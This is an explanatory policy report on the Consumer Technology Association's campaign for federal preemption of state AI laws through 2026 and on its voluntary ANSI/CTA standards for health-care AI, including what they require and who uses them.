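ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite a veto request from CCIA.

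### From a White House framework to a bill

Courts could strike down individual state laws, but only Congress could replace them with national rules. In January 2026, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) asked a House subcommittee chaired by Jay Obernolte to "enshrine the national framework" in law. On March 20, the White House published its own proposals for Congress, which would preempt many state laws in favor of a "minimally burdensome national standard." The proposals had no legal force, but the administration wanted Congress to turn them into law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer.

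The Consumer Technology Association's *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration's National AI Framework* (2026) welcomed the plan as a way to "end the chaos of conflicting state AI laws." This time CTA also accepted the need for some rules, agreeing that children need special protection and that lawmakers should regulate harmful deepfakes. Both are among the subjects on which states have been most active, and both had come up in the fight over the moratorium. But legislators in states with leading AI laws objected to losing the power to enforce their safety and discrimination rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

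In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Unlike the moratorium, the draft paired preemption with transparency and auditing rules for developers of frontier models, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described this as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers."

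This was close to the trade CTA had proposed in 2023, but CTA was less enthusiastic than it had been in March. In *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026), Fabrizio said the draft "helps advance the conversation" but neither endorsed nor criticized its terms. CTA may have disliked the new duties or may just have been waiting for a final text.

Opponents thought the states were giving up too much. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." At the December debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected to a three-year ban, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wants states to keep control of children's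 online safety, deepfakes and fraud.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers about transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary lists SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. States could keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors and their rules on how companies use AI.

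The bill would therefore do little for the start-ups in CTA's letters. The company selling rental software would still face state laws on automated decisions, while the largest AI developers would gain a single set of rules on catastrophic risk. Even so, ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, considered the preemption too strong because it would begin at once and never expire, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to set up.

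### CTA's record in California

CTA also fights state laws before they pass. It opposed at least five AI bills in California's 2025–2026 session, according to CalMatters' Digital Democracy database. These included SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI developers and requires incident reporting (Center Forward, 2026), and AB 853, on labeling AI-generated content. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in the fall of 2025.

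A third, AB 1018, concerned automated decision systems. CTA's 2023 Framework would have attached extra federal duties to some of these systems. The database doesn't give CTA's reasons, and a group may oppose a bill because of a few clauses. But CTA also opposed SB 7, on automated systems in employment, and AB 412, on copyrighted material in AI training data. It opposed incident reporting in California, then politely welcomed a federal draft that would have put transparency and auditing duties on the same kind of developer. CTA seems to mind such duties less when Congress imposes them, which fits its stated belief that AI regulation "must be at the federal level."

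### CTA among its allies

Much of the campaign would have happened without CTA. House Republicans and Cruz had written the moratorium before CTA sent its June letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told Cruz that complying with 50 sets of rules would be hard. Alvarez notes that large AI companies and several trade groups asked the White House for preemption in early 2025 and then lobbied for the moratorium. In January 2026, other organizations urged Congress to temporarily preempt certain state laws (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026).

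CTA's statements are also hard to tell apart from its allies' statements. On the day of the executive order, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised Trump for tackling the "patchwork" and voiced concern for small businesses. On the day of the White House framework, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) praised a plan to prevent a "50-state patchwork," much as CTA did. CTA's mixed membership was its distinctive contribution, because it let the group present preemption as a cause that small companies supported. Alvarez accepts that some small AI firms worry about the cost of different state laws, but argues that the largest companies stand to gain at least as much from preemption.

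### Where matters stand in December 2026

No federal law overrides state AI laws in general. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, but not the full text. The revision would change the bill's preemption clause to set a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would remain in force.

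Following the November elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Schruers said at the same debate that the objective is a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." A federal floor would set a common minimum, but companies would still have to follow stricter state rules, an outcome CTA has spent more than a year trying to prevent.

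CTA does not appear to have said whether it would accept a federal floor. It also does not seem to have responded publicly to the White House Accord, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, and that leave state laws in place. It has continued to comment on other policies, including energy permitting in November.

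## The standards for AI in health care

While CTA was lobbying against state AI laws, it was writing voluntary standards for AI in health care. It has published six since 2020, and it offers industry standards to federal agencies as an alternative to some mandates.

### How CTA makes a standard

CTA's AI committee, known as R13, oversees the work and has a working group on health care. In January 2025, CTA (2025) announced that R13 had started a project on monitoring health AI after release, and invited anyone interested to contact its staff to join. The participants draft a text and revise it until they reach consensus, which requires considering objections and reaching broad agreement but does not require a unanimous vote. CTA's standards program as a whole has more than 70 committees and smaller groups and about 1,100 participants, according to CTA slides on the Food and Drug Administration's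 website.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, accredits CTA, meaning it accepts CTA's procedures for writing standards. It can also approve individual documents that CTA writes. ANSI's *New American National Standard for AI in Health Care* (2020) defines an American National Standard as a document sponsored by an accredited developer that has achieved consensus, met ANSI's procedural requirements, and received ANSI's approval. CTA can also publish standards without that approval. Approved standards carry the prefix "ANSI/CTA."

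ANSI's approval shows that the process was open to interested parties, not that following the standard makes a product safer. Press reports often leave this unclear. Digital Watch's *US CTA unveils new trustworthiness standard for healthcare AI* describes the standard itself as "accredited" by ANSI, and AI Standards Hub's *ANSI/CTA 2116* (2023), an entry in a British catalogue, names ANSI and not CTA as the organization behind the bias standard. Readers could easily conclude that an independent body had written or tested the standards.

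| Standard | Subject | Published | American National Standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2089 | General AI definitions | 2020 | First edition yes; the revised 2089-A has no ANSI prefix |
| 2089.1 | Definitions for health AI | 2020 | Yes, but ANSI's store now marks it "Historical" |
| 2090 | Trustworthiness | 2021 | Yes |
| 2107-A | Managing and protecting data | By 2024 | Yes |
| 2116 | Identifying and managing bias | 2023 | Yes |
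| 2135 | Testing predictive tools before release | 2025 | Yes |
| 2136 | Monitoring predictive tools after release | 2026 | Unclear; no ANSI prefix |

The prefixes come mostly from a list in *Standards Drive Public-Private Partnership Model*, a presentation by Haresign, CTA's senior director of technology and standards. The "Historical" label on the store page for ANSI's *Definitions/Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2020) suggests that the 2020 edition is no longer current. The prefix for 2135, *Performance Verification and Validation for Predictive Health AI Solutions*, appears in CTA's shop but not on its main website. The missing prefix on the main website's page for 2136 is therefore weak evidence that ANSI has not approved that standard.

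The first two standards mainly define terms. The general one defines more than 30, including "machine learning" and "model bias," and the health one adds 11, according to Electronic Health Reporter. Shared definitions are useful because a hospital and a software company can't agree on what a product must do if they mean different things by "assistive intelligence." Such definitions also benefit from wide input, and 52 organizations contributed to the health ones.

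### What the trustworthiness standard requires

CTA convened more than 60 organizations to develop ANSI/CTA-2090, a trustworthiness standard for AI in health care, according to ANSI's *CTA Launches New Trustworthiness Standard for AI in Health Care* (2021). The full text, CTA's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), divides trust into three parts. Human trust depends on whether people can understand and use a product. Technical trust depends on the data and how developers handle it, and regulatory trust depends on compliance with the law.

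In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a developer must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. The section on how people interact with AI contains 11 recommendations and one requirement. It recommends that developers "make clear what the system can and cannot do" and help users understand how often it makes mistakes, but requires only that they "make it easy to edit, refine, or recover" when the output is wrong.

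Later sections turn some of these recommendations into requirements. Two pages on, developers *shall* set failure and success rates for the product and communicate them to "stakeholders," including patients, clinicians and regulators. They *shall* also explain the model's accuracy in plain language. Telling people how often the system fails is optional in the first list, so a company that relied on that list alone could get its obligations wrong.

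The technical part is mostly requirements. Developers must document where their data came from and how they processed and checked it. To show why, the standard describes a Canadian company that trained a speech test for Alzheimer's disease only on native English speakers. The model treated pauses and unfamiliar pronunciation as signs of the disease, so it wrongly flagged non-native speakers more often. But some requirements are too vague to check. One is that developers "make the right decisions on dataset composition" so that the results will be fair, and the standard doesn't explain how to measure fairness.

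The privacy clauses are firmer. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, often doesn't cover data from wearables. When HIPAA doesn't cover someone's data, the standard gives that person a right to know whether a company will use it to train algorithms, and participation must be "on an opt-in basis."

The section on regulatory trust is about a page long and never uses the word "shall". It recommends that makers of AI medical devices follow established international standards for software, risk management and usability. An earlier section does contain a requirement on data security, but it only obliges developers to follow rules that already apply to them.

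### A watch that detects falls

Suppose a company sells a watch that detects when an older person has fallen and alerts a caregiver. To conform to ANSI/CTA-2090, the company would have to explain what the watch predicts and, as far as it knows, which signals the model relies on, such as a sudden drop followed by stillness. It would also have to disclose limits in the training data. If it had trained the model on young volunteers falling onto mats, it would have to warn that the watch might work less well for a frail 85-year-old. It would have to state in the manual whether the watch calls for help by itself or asks the wearer first.

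The company would also have to describe how and how often it monitors the watch's performance after sale. It would set "variation limits" and notify the appropriate people if performance fell outside them.

The standard uses a false fall alarm to illustrate the duty to support correction of data. In the example, a health care provider changes the record to confirm that the person did not fall. The wearer might not be able to make that change, because the standard only requires the developer to "consider if and how" end users can remove or change incorrect data.

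The standard sets no minimum accuracy. Each company chooses its own performance figures and limits, then publishes them. For example, one watch might catch 70 percent of falls and have a lower limit of 60 percent, while a rival catches 95 percent and has a limit of 90 percent. If the rival's rate slipped to 89 percent, its maker would have to notify people. The first watch's maker would have nothing to report, even though its watch misses nearly three times as many falls.

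ANSI/CTA-2090 covers everything from activity trackers to software that interprets medical scans, so a single threshold would be hard to write. Published fall-detection rates could help buyers choose between watches, but the standard prescribes no common test. One company could measure staged falls in a laboratory and another real falls at home, and their rates would not be comparable.

The standard also doesn't keep poor watches off the market. Its opening notice states that CTA standards "shall not in any respect preclude" companies from making or selling products that don't conform, which is normal for a voluntary standard. The document has no procedure for checking a company's claim that a product conforms, although the FTC could pursue a company that lied about it.

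### Testing before and after release

CTA-2135, which CTA (2025) announced on September 10, 2025, fills some of these gaps for predictive tools, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of breast cancer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Consumer Technology Association releases predictive health AI standard for developers*, the standard requires developers to test a model at other sites and in real-world settings, and to report how its accuracy there compares with the initial results. This addition is important because a model can do well on data from the hospital where its developer trained it and badly elsewhere. Developers also need a plan for "drift," the decline in accuracy that can occur as patients or medical practice change.

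They must also report the number, age and gender of the people in the final model's data. Disclosing race and ethnicity is only a suggestion, which is surprising from a group that had published a standard on bias two years earlier. Without data on race and ethnicity, a hospital would struggle to tell whether a tool had been tested on patients like its own.

Developers have to report at least one measure of accuracy. One option is the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a tool detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. If 100 people fall, a watch that detects 80 of the falls and raises 60 false alarms has the same F1 score, 0.67, as a watch that detects 50 and raises no false alarms. The first misses 20 falls and the second misses 50. A caregiver would want to know that, but a developer could meet the minimum by reporting only the F1 score. Fierce Healthcare describes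 the requirements as "specific," but mentions no score that a product has to reach.

CTA-2136, the standard on monitoring, followed in September 2026. CTA (2026) says it will help organizations detect drift and will require more openness about performance and model updates. But according to the scope note for CTA's *Operations and Monitoring of Predictive Health AI Solutions*, the standard does not identify the real-world results that should trigger retraining, which leaves that decision to its users.

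Neither standard covers generative AI, including chatbots, though CTA plans to address it in a later version of CTA-2135. On the day it launched CTA-2136, CTA also published research in which 41 percent of consumers used AI, social media or both to look for non-emergency health information, and many of them presumably asked a chatbot.

### Who uses the standards

There is little evidence that anyone has to follow these standards, or that many companies do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can formally recognize a standard, which lets device makers cite it when they apply for approval, but it does not appear to have recognized any of CTA's health AI standards. CTA's slides on the agency's website show only that the two have been in contact. No public procurement rule or US law seems to cite the standards, whereas state bills cite NIST's AI RMF.

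The best indirect evidence comes from CTA itself. In a letter to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on February 23, 2026, CTA (2026) listed four of its health AI standards and said it would welcome a discussion of how they could support the department's work. It named no agency, hospital or company that had adopted them, though adoption would have been a good selling point. (The four did not include the bias standard. CTA may just have been brief, but it was writing to an administration with little interest in rules on AI bias.)

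Some outside groups have shown interest in 2135. RadSite, which accredits medical imaging providers, co-sponsored a webinar on it in February 2026, according to its press release (RadSite, 2026), though a webinar is far less than certification. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has launched its own health AI certification for organizations from large health systems to small rural clinics. Hospitals already deal with the Joint Commission, so its program may reach them more easily than a document from a consumer electronics group.

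CTA has had more success with standards on other subjects. Haresign's presentation describes a voluntary agreement on television energy efficiency that involves a CTA test method, and draft CTA standards proposed for a federal cybersecurity label on connected devices. Government can give a CTA standard practical force when it has a program that needs one, but no such program has emerged for health AI.

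### Industry practice or federal mandates

The Consumer Technology Association argued for federal "restraint" in the health-care passages of its October 2025 filing with the White House. It said the administration should endorse "industry-driven best practices, such as those advanced by CTA," instead of "rigid federal mandates."

This request applied only to low-risk administrative tools, such as billing systems and scheduling bots, and to generative AI that communicates with patients, if clinicians review the output or patients receive a suitable disclosure. CTA also acknowledged in the filing that health care is already highly regulated. The best practices it cited were its privacy principles for health data, not its AI standards.

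The same filing objected to a federal rule that did overlap with those standards. Hospitals rely on federally certified records software to take part in some Medicare programs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, from January 2025, users of this software had to have access to 31 facts about any predictive tool in it, such as a sepsis alert. These included who had built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed and how its developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

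CTA complained that the rule ignored risk, covered only AI supplied through certified records software, and did not match emerging industry standards. The first complaint is reasonable, because a tool that predicts missed appointments needs less scrutiny than one that predicts sepsis. But the main disclosure requirements in ANSI/CTA-2090 make no exception for low-risk products either. They also require much of the same information as the federal list, including intended use, limits of the training data, performance and monitoring. A developer that already followed CTA's standard would have had many of the 31 facts ready. CTA therefore seems to have objected at least as much to disclosure being mandatory as to what developers had to disclose.

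A letter to the FDA two weeks later fits less well with CTA's standards. CTA (2025) wrote that training data sets are "not necessarily the best metric" for judging the transparency of generative AI, since they often contain proprietary information and do not guarantee good results. It preferred disclosure about testing. ANSI/CTA-2090 requires developers to document their data sources in enough detail for others to judge whether the sources are trustworthy. CTA was therefore asking a regulator to put less weight on information that its own standard treats as essential. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the letter was about generative AI and the standard predates its widespread use.

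In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which is responsible for the records software rule, proposed removing the disclosure requirement. It finalized the change on October 26, 2026, effective December 28. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back the rest of its plan, dropping 14 of 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. ONC still removed both the AI disclosure requirement and the risk-management duty.

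CTA got what it wanted, though the timing doesn't show that its filing was the reason. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) ties the rule to two of President Trump's executive orders on deregulation. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules.

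Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the disclosures at the bedside, but argues that the disclosures were mainly useful to the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some made the same point. Many of the affected tools also fall outside the FDA's device review. In February, the American Medical Informatics Association, a professional body, had warned in comments on the proposal that the cuts, including those to AI criteria, went further than it had advised (AMIA, 2026).

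The episode does offer one argument for industry standards, that they can outlast a change of government. The federal disclosure duty will have lasted less than two years, while CTA's trustworthiness standard is nearly six years old. Industry can also move quickly. CTA started work on 2135 in January 2025 and published it that September. TWICE's *CTA Launches New Health AI Standard* quotes Fabrizio praising how quickly CTA's committees reached consensus. But the companion standard on monitoring, begun the same month, took about 20 months.

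But a voluntary standard gives nobody the power to demand records from an uncooperative company. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, in which software helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance, shows why that power matters. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84 percent. The public learned of this because the agency had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them.

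CTA has not always presented industry standards as a replacement for federal rules. In its February 2026 letter to HHS, it said the department had "a clear role to play" in setting baseline "rules of the road," including on transparency and monitoring, and that industry standards should build on them. ONC has since removed much of that baseline for predictive tools in certified records software. Hospitals can still make the 31 disclosures, or CTA's standards, binding on sellers by writing them into purchase contracts. A large hospital system may be able to insist on such terms, but a rural clinic with one software supplier probably can't.
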